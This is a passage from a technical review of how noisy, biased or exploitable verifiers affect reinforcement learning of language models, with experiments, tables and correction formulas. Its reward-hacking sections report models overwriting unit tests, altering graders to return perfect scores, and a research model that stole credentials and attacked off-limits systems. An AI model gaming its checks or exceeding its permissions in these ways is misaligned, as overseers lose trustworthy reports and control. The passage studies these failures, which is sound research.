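Lv and colleagues also tried a reward that ignored correctness and instead gave a small amount for each of 40 phrases common in a well-trained model's answers, such as "we know that" and "let me check". Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the model kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space. Peak accuracy with correct rewards was only 5.6 points higher, and flipping 40% of those rewards lost 3.8 of the 5.6 points. By this measure, the noise did considerable harm, although the phrases carry some indirect information about what good answers look like.

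Some signal survives because flipping a whole group reverses every comparison in it at once. In GRPO, a flip changes each reward r to 1 − r, and so changes the group mean m to 1 − m. An answer's distance from the mean, r − m, becomes −(r − m), while the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage A therefore becomes exactly −A. If this happens to a share p of groups, then:

average advantage = (1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

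*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows mathematically that, before clipping, the average gradient update keeps 60% of its strength at p = 20% and 20% at p = 40%. The update points in the right direction as long as p is below 50%.

### Four patterns of error in code

Plesner and colleagues tested the idea on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems, using groups of 16 programs per problem, and scored it on 90 others. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a penalty of 0.25 for an answer that contained no code block. The noise flipped test results but did not change the penalty.

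With whole groups flipped, Plesner and colleagues averaged two fixed evaluations late in training. The average was 0.890 with clean rewards and stayed within one point of that at every tested noise rate up to 20%. It was 1.4 points below the clean-reward average at 25% noise and 2.0 points below at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it covers only variation between training runs, not the choice of 90 problems. The researchers say their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

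The damage was much clearer at higher rates. The best score in each run averaged 0.817 at 40% noise and 0.599 at 50%, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. Even at 50% noise, the model still beat its starting score of 0.487, probably partly because the noise didn't affect the penalty that taught it to write a code block.

They also compared four patterns of error, each at a rate of 10%:

| What one error flips | Best score | Final score |
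|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Every test, for all 16 programs | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One test, for all 16 programs | 0.893 | 0.881 |
| Every test, for one program | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| One test, for one program | 0.854 | 0.852 |

Lv and colleagues had argued that flipping single answers adds little effective noise and barely affects the final result. In this experiment, single-program errors did more harm than whole-group errors, though most patterns had only two runs.

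The way GRPO computes advantages may explain why. If all 16 programs in a group are correct, flipping every score leaves the rewards equal, so every advantage is 0 and the group produces no update. If errors instead affect each program independently at a rate of 10%, there is an 81% chance that at least one program gets the wrong score. If exactly one does, that correct program gets an advantage of −3.87. Such mistaken updates average out over many groups, but they add variance. Independent errors also shrink the average update by raising the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. When 90% of programs are correct, independent errors at a rate of 10% leave about 62% of the average update, while whole-group flips at the same rate leave 80%.

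### Models as verifiers

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and fell to 0.652, while the scores the verifier assigned kept rising. Each result comes from one run.

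Both verifiers accepted over 90% of correct outputs (high recall), but the smaller one had lower precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. According to the revised version of the paper, the data cannot show that precision matters more than recall, partly because precision depends on the model in training as well as on the verifier. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones has a precision of 95% when the model is right 80% of the time, but only 66% when it is right 30% of the time. The smaller verifier's lower precision could therefore partly result from the poor model it trained.

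A separate experiment varied the false positive and false negative rates, but it could not separate their effects either. For each group, one random draw determined whether every passing test was marked as failing, and another determined whether every failing test was marked as passing. If only one happened, all programs got the same score and the group provided no training signal about correctness. If both happened, every test result in the group was reversed. Swapping the two rates does not change the chance of each outcome, so the experiment could not show which kind of error is worse.

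Lv and colleagues saw a similar drop with weak reward models on open-ended requests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reward models that picked the better of two responses 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. In head-to-head comparisons, the model trained with the 85% accurate reward model had more wins than losses, by 4% of cases against the model trained at 75% accuracy and by about 25% against the one trained at 65%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the 65% accurate reward model was only 15 percentage points better than chance. Its scores also varied less, which may have contributed to the result.

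### The case against tolerance

Zhu and Kang argue that the apparent tolerance comes partly from bad data. They inspected mathematics answers that Shao and colleagues' experiment had used as wrong labels, and 8 of the first 20 they sampled were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list all acceptable answers to every question, and removed each label that a rule-based checker or a GPT-5 judge matched to that list. This left 12,769 questions. They call the 16.4% they removed a minimum estimate of the share of correct labels, but the procedure also removes any wrong label that matches one of GPT-5 Pro's mistakes, so the true share could be slightly lower.

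After 600 training steps on the cleaned wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower than the same model trained on correct ones, by 9.0% on MATH-500, 10.0% on the AIME competition problems and 8.5% on the AMC ones. (These appear to be percentage points, and the figures below follow that reading.) It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. It beat the untrained model when each question allowed one attempt, but scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model when several were allowed. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

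This weakens one of Shao and colleagues' results. Wrong labels beat the reward for boxed answers by about 10 points, but correct labels mixed in with the wrong ones may explain this. Mislabeled data cannot explain the gain from random rewards, however, because those rewards don't use labels.

Zhu and Kang also trained a model on random labels, such as an arbitrary whole number from 1 to 1,000, and it ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. These labels differ from Shao and colleagues' random rewards, which accepted half of all answers. A model rarely matches an arbitrary number, so most groups of answers would earn only zeros and provide no training signal. A wrong answer that matches by luck gets a very large advantage.

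Their other experiment used errors people had actually made. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the 600 BIRD database questions described earlier, once with the original answers and once with corrections to the 62% that needed them. They tested the models on a separate set that other researchers had already corrected. Training on the original answers lowered scores by 5.7 to 12.1 points, depending on the model, compared with training on the corrected ones.

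In the mathematics experiment, the observed reward averaged 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones. The wrong labels came from the model's own outputs, so they were easy for it to reproduce. A developer who compared only the reward curves would have preferred the run that produced the worse model.

### Calculating J for each question

The earlier formula for J helps explain why the same nominal error rate can have such different effects. None of these studies reports J for each question, so the following numbers are inferred from its definition.

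Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 50% of the time, one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and other wrong answers 30% of the time. If the answer key lists that particular wrong answer as correct, J is minus the false positive rate, as explained earlier. The verifier accepts 20 of every 50 wrong answers, so J is −0.4.

When a question's answer key is wrong, the average advantage in GRPO is +2 for the answer in the key and −0.5 for every other answer, including the right one. If one question in ten has a wrong key like this and the other keys are correct, the average J is still 0.86.

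The effect of a wrong key depends on what the model already tends to answer:

| Situation | Right answer | Answer in the wrong key | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 50% | – | 1 |
| Wrong key that the model never matches | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Wrong key in the example | 50% | 20% | −0.4 |
| Wrong key that is the model's most common answer | 20% | 40% | −0.5 |
| Correct key with the reward flipped | 50% | – | −1 |

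*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label influences training only if the model can generate an answer that matches it. If the model never does, every reward is 0 and the question has no effect. The labels in Shao and colleagues' experiment could harm training because they were the model's most common mistakes.

On a single question, a flipped reward is worse than a wrong key because it accepts every wrong answer instead of just one. If half the questions have wrong keys like the one in the example, the average J is 0.3, while flipping half the rewards makes it 0. This may be why flipping 50% of rewards ruined Lv and colleagues' training, while 50% wrong labels lowered the MATH-500 score of Zhu and Kang's model by only about 3 points.

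Negative J on every question does not necessarily make a model worse on new questions. Wrong answer keys reward different mistakes on different questions, so the model cannot easily carry those mistakes over to a test. It can carry over habits that earn reward on every question, such as finishing the solution and boxing the answer. This would explain why Zhu and Kang's model improved even when every label was wrong, and why it did no better than when it was rewarded for boxing its answers.

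### How far the results conflict

The measured losses are closer together than the papers' conclusions suggest:

| Experiment | Does the same error repeat? | Loss compared with clean rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, 10% of groups flipped | No, redrawn each time | 0.6 points |
| Zhu and Kang, 10% wrong labels | Yes, for three passes | 1.5 points |
| Lv and colleagues, 40% of questions flipped | Probably not, questions seen once | 3.8 points |
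| Zhu and Kang, 50% wrong labels | Yes, for three passes | about 3 points |
| Zhu and Kang, all labels wrong | Yes, for three passes | 9.0 points |
| Zhu and Kang, BIRD questions, 62% needing correction | Yes, for ten passes | 5.7–12.1 points |

In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, the difference between the two estimates at an error rate of 10% is well within the uncertainty. Lv and colleagues describe a loss of 3.8 points as slight, while Zhu and Kang treat losses of a similar size as evidence that noise is destructive. Which description is fair depends on whether one compares the loss with the whole gain from training or only with the part that requires correct rewards.

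The studies differ in whether errors repeat. Plesner and colleagues' model saw each problem about 33 times in 260 steps, with fresh errors each time, so the correct reward could outweigh the errors on every problem as long as fewer than half of the groups were flipped. Lv and colleagues show results for 150 steps of 128 questions, which cover at most 19,200 of the 57,000 available. Their model probably never saw a question twice, and so had no chance to memorise a wrong reward for it. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels stayed the same on every pass, as errors in a real answer key do. They criticise Lv and colleagues for using randomly drawn errors, which they consider a poor model of a fixed checker with fixed answers. Plesner and colleagues also say that their own controlled noise does not represent a verifier's persistent blind spots.

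Noise tolerance also depends on the base model. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Even on the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, only the non-random rewards clearly helped, which fits the collapse that Lv and colleagues saw when half the rewards were flipped. Lv and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly, although it learned little from clean rewards too. They conclude that mainly models that already reason well tolerate noise. But noise still hurt large, capable models in the BIRD experiment, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Strong models may need little correct feedback to bring out skills they already have, but repeated errors may still teach them the wrong thing on a task where they need the feedback.

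If noise only slows learning, the gap between noisy and clean training should narrow as training continues. In Zhu and Kang's experiment it widened, because the model trained on wrong labels peaked at around step 200 and then declined, while the one trained on correct labels kept improving until about step 600. A comparison at step 200 would have shown a smaller gap. Shao and colleagues stopped at 300 steps, and Lv and colleagues show only 150 because the scores had levelled off, so neither study rules out a later decline.

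Reporting peak scores hides such declines and favours runs that are evaluated more often. Plesner and colleagues evaluated most of their later noisy runs every 10 steps but the clean ones every 20, which gave the noisy runs about twice as many chances at a lucky high score. They added the comparison at fixed steps for this reason. Peak scores can mislead even without noise. Their Llama model, trained on clean rewards, peaked at 0.658 and finished at 0.505. To stop training at the peak, a developer needs a trusted test to detect it, and a noisy training reward cannot serve as that test. With the 4-billion-parameter verifier, the observed reward was still rising long after the model's true performance had begun to fall.

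## What does an agent learn when the errors follow a pattern?

A verifier's error rates stay the same throughout training if its errors are random, but change if they are systematic. The rates change even though the verifier stays the same, because the agent learns to write more of the answers that the verifier wrongly accepts and fewer of those it wrongly rejects.

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also every answer that contains the word "python". Before training, a model uses the word in 10% of its answers, all of them wrong, and gets 20% of its other answers right, so 82% of all its answers are wrong. The verifier accepts 10 of every 82 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 12%, so J is 0.88. Random noise at that rate would slow early learning by about a quarter. But a "python" answer earns the reward every time, while other answers earn it one time in five. If the model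 switches entirely to "python" answers, its accuracy falls to 0, the false positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to 0.

J never becomes negative in this example, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that the model will improve or at worst stay the same. But the equation does not cover a verifier that favours one kind of wrong answer. The model could learn to give right answers, since they also earn the full reward, but the word "python" works on every question and is much easier to learn than a different right answer for each one.

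### Planted errors in decimal sums

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues built verifiers of this kind. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Software can compute the exact answers, so the researchers could deliberately add errors to the reward and still track true accuracy. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and at each step the model answered 64 new questions four times each. The table gives accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

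| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
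| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm, because the model could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false negative rate started near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language-detection program. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though after a longer delay than with the formula marker.

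Egashira and colleagues call this pattern "delayed" training, but for OLMo that is partly an extrapolation. Two of its runs with false negatives ended 9 and 13.5 points below the clean run, and 500 steps are too few to show whether those gaps would close. The label also describes only accuracy, and a model that has switched to Chinese has learned something its designers did not want, even if its answers are correct. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model cannot earn reward there and learns nothing about that subject.

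Accepting near-misses pushed the false positive rate close to 1 by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the reward, so rewards within a group hardly differed, and learning stopped while many answers were still slightly wrong. Qwen's score rose to 69.2%, but some of that gain probably came from more consistent answers instead of better arithmetic, because the model already scored 53.3% before training when the researchers sampled its answers less randomly.

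The model trained on the trigger word "Certainly" began its answer with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. The model trained on "python" wrote Python-like code that it could not run and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The same split between plateau and collapse appeared in repeated runs, with two other training algorithms, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

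### What separates a plateau from a collapse

A trigger brings a whole style of answer with it, and the result depends on how good that style is. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average advantage, under perfect scoring, of the answers that contain t

For example, suppose one answer in a group of four is right. Perfect scoring gives the right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the trigger appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, C is +0.58. If it appears only in wrong answers, C is −0.58.

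They then repeated the experiment on OLMo with dozens of three-token phrases as triggers, training a separate model for each. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of them illustrate the results:

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
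| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. "To the result" appears in ordinary worked solutions, and a model that uses it more often still does the calculation. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and the model trained on it kept repeating the prompt instead of answering.

"Let me verify" has almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but was half as common at the start, and it died out. This is a little surprising because an answer with the phrase always earns 1, so it never scores below its group's average. The model probably learned mostly from answers without the phrase, which were far more common, and moved towards a style of solution in which the phrase rarely appears. If so, whether a rare bad habit takes over depends on whether it spreads before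 the model gets good at the task.

This competition would also explain the results when the verifier accepted "python" answers only some of the time. At an acceptance rate of 80%, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error. At that rate, answering "python" earns less than doing the arithmetic once a model gets more than half its sums right.

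A verifier with fewer errors can also produce a worse model. In one experiment, the researchers took a verifier that accepted near-misses on both sides of the right answer and made it accept only those above, or only those below. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but accuracy ended lower than with the full range, especially for OLMo. To see why, suppose the right answer is 100 and a model's guesses scatter around its target with a standard deviation of 5. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, the best target is 100, and 95% of guesses pass. If it accepts only 100 to 110, 48% of guesses pass with a target of 100 and 68% pass with a target of 105, so the model learns to overestimate.

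The starting model matters as much as the verifier, so a developer who tests a verifier on one model won't know how it will affect another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" in training, so the error tied to that word had no effect on it. Accepting near-misses only held back the other models, but it made this one collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, one part in ten thousand.

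When a perfect verifier replaced the faulty one on every tenth step, runs that had reached a plateau continued to improve, but the collapsing runs needed it on every second step. In most of the rescued runs, the model kept writing the trigger but also learned to do the arithmetic. The faulty verifier then gave every answer a 1, so the model learned only from the steps with perfect scoring.

### Judges that test well and train badly

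Huang and colleagues saw a similar collapse without deliberately adding any errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions, using a rule-based checker to grade each answer and a small language model to regrade the ones the checker rejected. With an off-the-shelf language model, the best average score on six benchmarks was 58.3%, compared with 55.1% for the checker alone. This difference of 3.2 points fell to 2.0 when GPT-4o graded the benchmarks instead of a rule-based checker.

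The researchers then fine-tuned the second judge to make it more accurate. On a fixed set of answers that the checker had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. About 450 steps into training with the fine-tuned judge, however, the observed reward jumped while GPT-4o's grades for samples of the model's answers did not. The model had learned to exploit the judge, which accepted a single character such as "{" or a long string of gibberish. The model's benchmark accuracy then fell and training collapsed.

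This failure would not have shown up in a 400-step trial. It also would not have shown up in a table of best scores, because the failed run's best average was 58.1%, almost the same as with the original judge.

Testing the judges directly for weaknesses did not predict the collapse much better. Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of trick answer and measured how often each judge accepted them. Fine-tuning raised the judge's acceptance rate for openings such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct" from 21.7% to 35.0%. But it lowered the rate for gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, and gibberish was one of the two tricks used by the model trained with the fine-tuned judge. The model trained with the original judge never used gibberish, even though that judge accepted it more often. Such tests can show that a weakness exists, but a model must also happen to produce the trick during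 training before the reward can reinforce it.

A judge can be both accurate and hard to trick. xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, had 90% precision and 78% recall on the fixed set, and it accepted at most about 1% of the trick answers in each of the six main categories.

### Lists in place of rules

The errors so far came from verifiers that accepted answers they should have rejected. A verifier can also work as written and still reward the wrong behaviour. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound, and asked for a rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked whether the rule gave every train in the task its correct label.

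A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains one by one. Some answers were plain lists, and others were lists disguised as rules, which called a train eastbound if it had any of several individually named cars. This is misspecification, since even a flawless check of the labels would accept the list. The designers wanted a rule that would also work on new trains, but they rewarded correct labels on the old ones.

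Helff and colleagues counted these lists by renaming the trains and cars, which leaves a real rule valid but breaks a list. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks:

| Model | Lists that passed as rules | Hardest tasks solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
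| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |

The researchers conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR because eight models they classed as trained without it produced no lists. The table supports this less firmly than they suggest, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, GPT-5 nano alone produced about three-quarters of all the lists, and two OLMo models trained with RLVR produced none. More reasoning effort made GPT-5 mini list more often, but also find far more real rules.

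Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with a verifier that renamed the objects before checking. With the original verifier, the reward for passing and the reward for a real rule rose together until about step 250. After that, only the reward for passing kept rising, and it ended about 3.5 points ahead on a 10-point scale. With the renaming verifier, the two rewards stayed together throughout. The runs differed only in the reward, so the original verifier taught the model to list objects instead of giving a real rule, though each verifier was tested in only one run.

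### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general statement of this problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law has several forms, and the simplest, the regressional form, needs no trickery on the agent's part. Write an answer's observed reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true reward and X is the error. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer with a high U usually has a fairly good V and a fairly lucky X. On average, V makes up half of U, so an answer that scores 4 has a true reward of about 2.

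If a developer samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer scores 3.5 on average, but its true value averages only 1.8. With 10,000 answers, the averages are 5.4 and 2.7. The score is too high in both cases, but choosing from more answers still yields a better one. Scoring the chosen answer again with the same judge won't reveal the overestimate if the judge makes the same error on that answer each time.

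The outcome changes if a few errors are far larger than the rest. Suppose every error is at least 1, and the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x². Then, on average, one error in 10,000 exceeds 100. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's true reward, normal errors | Winner's true reward, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | about 0.3 |
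| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring answer is the one with the largest error, and its true reward is close to that of an answer picked at random. Choosing from more answers makes the result worse. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true reward of answers scoring above a threshold falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises.

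Their main result is that the KL penalty, which developers rely on to keep a model where its reward is accurate, gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. In the example above, an error larger than 10,000 occurs once in 100 million answers. A model that raises this to once in 1,000 answers adds about 20 to its average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.01. With errors above one million, the model gets the same gain from one in 100,000 answers, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00015. By using ever rarer and larger errors, a model can raise its average reward without limit while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so their average quality hardly changes.

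By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed (normally distributed, for example) and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. They tested two reward models, networks trained on human preferences to score answers, and found mostly light tails. For one of them, they also searched for inputs with extreme scores. A model that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13. The theorem about heavy-tailed errors therefore describes a possible failure of future reward signals more than a documented failure of these two models.

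Rewards of 0 and 1 have no tail, so heavy tails cannot explain the "python" collapse. The assumption of independence failed in that case because the verifier wrongly accepted answers in a style that was worse than average. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice, and that the obvious ways of weakening the assumption do not work.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported in 2022 that more capable agents in simulated environments often exploited misspecified rewards more, sometimes with a sudden drop in true reward past a certain level of capability. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that optimizing a model for a reward model's score begins to reduce its true performance once the model moves too far from its starting point. Later experiments complicate both findings. GPT-5 listed trains far less often than the smaller GPT-5 nano, perhaps because it could find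 the real rules. The "Certainly" and "python" models both changed their answers to suit a trigger, but only one lost the ability to add, which suggests that distance from the starting point is a poor guide to the harm.

### Reward hacking in large training runs

Coding agents can often access the program that scores them, so they can exploit more than a judge's blind spots. Helff and colleagues cite reports of models that overwrote unit tests, deleted assertions or ended a program early to get a passing score. *Steering RL training*, a post on methods for preventing this, describes a Qwen model that could either solve coding problems or overwrite the function that ran the tests. In every observed run, the model learned to overwrite the function within about 80 to 100 steps, and it did so 79% of the time in the evaluation.

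Laboratories have reported similar behaviour in their own models. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that cheating on tasks increased more late in training than any other misaligned behaviour Anthropic measured. In tests of dangerous capabilities, the model twice altered the scoring system to always return a perfect score. In two other cases, it used an unfair method, such as administrator access to the correct answers, after reasoning about whether this was ethical. These cases are too few to show how often the behaviour occurs.

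OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists better grading during reinforcement learning as one of the changes that improved the model's alignment. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also changed the pre-training data, so the figure does not show how much the better grading contributed.

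The most detailed evidence on how reward hacking spreads comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They describe the result as a plausible picture of a normal training run without Anthropic's efforts to prevent and detect hacking. The model, named Hacker-Opus, learned to exploit the environments and then misbehaved in situations unlike them.

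Several tests simulated recent security incidents, including the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hacker-Opus stole credentials, moved through the simulated computer cluster and tried to take over the grader. In another simulation, the researchers told it that it had access to the real internet and that outside systems were off limits. It attacked an outside system anyway, after describing that system as real. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building bioweapons. The same model before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

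Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader, or no misaligned action that would earn reward. The researchers found no signs of self-preservation, sabotage of research or pursuit of reward beyond the current task. They describe it as a model that seeks reward within each episode, and warn that ordinary alignment tests would hardly reveal a problem.

They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training could plausibly have contributed to the real incidents. The experiment shows that training on hackable environments can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the incidents, which involved other models with other training. The comparison with the earlier version also does not separate the effect of hacking from that of a long run of reinforcement learning that rewarded task success.

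Hacking can spread partly because a reward does not determine which lesson a model learns from it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Similarly, a model that earns reward by overwriting a test might learn a trick for that one test or learn to look for whatever satisfies the grader. Both lessons earn the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

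EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives some evidence that models trained on some exploits can learn to use other types. The researchers fine-tuned two open models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. Both models found about 35% of these exploits when the prompt asked for them, but they differed widely in how often they used exploits without being asked. GPT-OSS 20B did so in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

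The text around an exploit also affects what a model learns from it. In work Anthropic published in October 2025, researchers trained a model on demonstrations of test hacking whose prompts explicitly asked for the hack, and the model did not learn to hack without being asked. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that texts discussing reward hacking by Claude, without demonstrating it, could make a model hack either more or less often.

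## Can the learning algorithm correct for known error rates?

If a verifier's errors are random and a developer knows how often they occur, the developer can convert the observed reward into a number whose average equals the true reward. With a pass/fail reward, this conversion only shifts and rescales the scores, and it cannot correct errors specific to particular questions or answers.

### Inverting a table of errors

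The idea comes from supervised learning, where Natarajan and colleagues used it in 2013 for mislabelled training examples. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, extended it to agents. They describe the errors with a confusion matrix C, a table whose entry in row j and column k is the probability that the agent observes reward k when the true reward is j. Let R be the list of possible true rewards, and S the list of substitutes that the agent will use in place of the observed ones. The substitutes have the right average in every row if

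C × S = R, which gives S = C⁻¹ × R

The inverse exists unless the determinant of C is zero. With two reward values, the determinant is Youden's J.

In CartPole, one of their test tasks, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns +1 for every step until the pole falls, up to 200 steps. Suppose noise turns 70% of these rewards into −1. An average step then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the agent does best by dropping the pole at once. The formula replaces each observed +1 with 5.67 and leaves each observed −1 unchanged. The average becomes 0.3 × 5.67 − 0.7 × 1 = 1, so the agent again does best by keeping the pole up.

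A constant error was harmless in the earlier examples because each answer received a single score. In CartPole, the error recurs at every step, and the agent controls the number of steps. At a noise level of 0.7, a standard deep Q-learning agent scored about 17 when trained on the noisy rewards and 186 when trained on the substitutes.

Wang and colleagues also trained agents on five Atari games. At a noise level of 0.3, substitute rewards based on the true confusion matrix raised the combined score by 120%, and those based on an estimated matrix raised it by 81%. The combined score is a sum of raw scores, so games with large scores dominate it. Carnival accounted for 70% of the gain with the estimated matrix, while the score on Seaquest fell.

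To estimate the matrix, the algorithm collects repeated readings for the same action in the same situation, treats the most common reading as the true reward, and counts how often the others differ from it. This works only if the true reward stays fixed and the errors are redrawn for each reading. If a faulty unit test always rejects the same correct program, the readings never differ, and the method would estimate an error rate of zero. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that any agent can be misled if nothing is known about how the reward is corrupted.

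Continuous rewards can be handled by dividing their range into intervals and treating each interval as one reward value. Narrower intervals reduce the rounding error but require estimating a larger table of probabilities. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the error model so that the observed rewards can stay continuous.

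### Backward and forward corrections

Cai and colleagues adapted the idea to language models with pass/fail rewards. Their backward correction starts from the earlier relation, in which the average observed reward is the false positive rate plus J times the true reward, and solves it for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false positive rate) / J

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. An accepted answer scores (1 − 0.1)/0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a rejected one scores (0 − 0.1)/0.7 ≈ −0.14. The verifier accepts 80% of right answers, so they average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so they average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

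Their forward correction changes the weight of each answer in the gradient and needs only the false negative rate:

weight = observed reward − (1 − false negative rate)

The verifier accepts a right answer with probability 1 − false negative rate, so the average weight of a right answer is 0. The average weight of a wrong answer is the false positive rate minus (1 − false negative rate), which is −J. In both cases, the average weight equals J × (true reward − 1). The −1 is the same for every answer and drops out of the average gradient, which leaves J times the gradient that perfect scoring would give.

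| Score used in training | Accepted | Rejected | Average for right answers | Average for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward correction | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

The derivation also shows that the forward correction would give the same average gradient if it subtracted a different constant, or none at all. Under random noise, uncorrected rewards already point the average update in the right direction, so both corrections change only the size and variance of the updates.

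As J approaches 0, the backward correction's scores grow without limit because it divides by J, while the forward weights are always exactly 1 apart. The next table compares the average difference in score between right and wrong answers with the standard deviation of the scores, for a verifier that accepts half of all answers.

| J | Backward: difference / standard deviation | Forward: difference / standard deviation |
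|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 / 0.71 | 0.7 / 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 / 2.5 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 / 10 | 0.05 / 0.5 |

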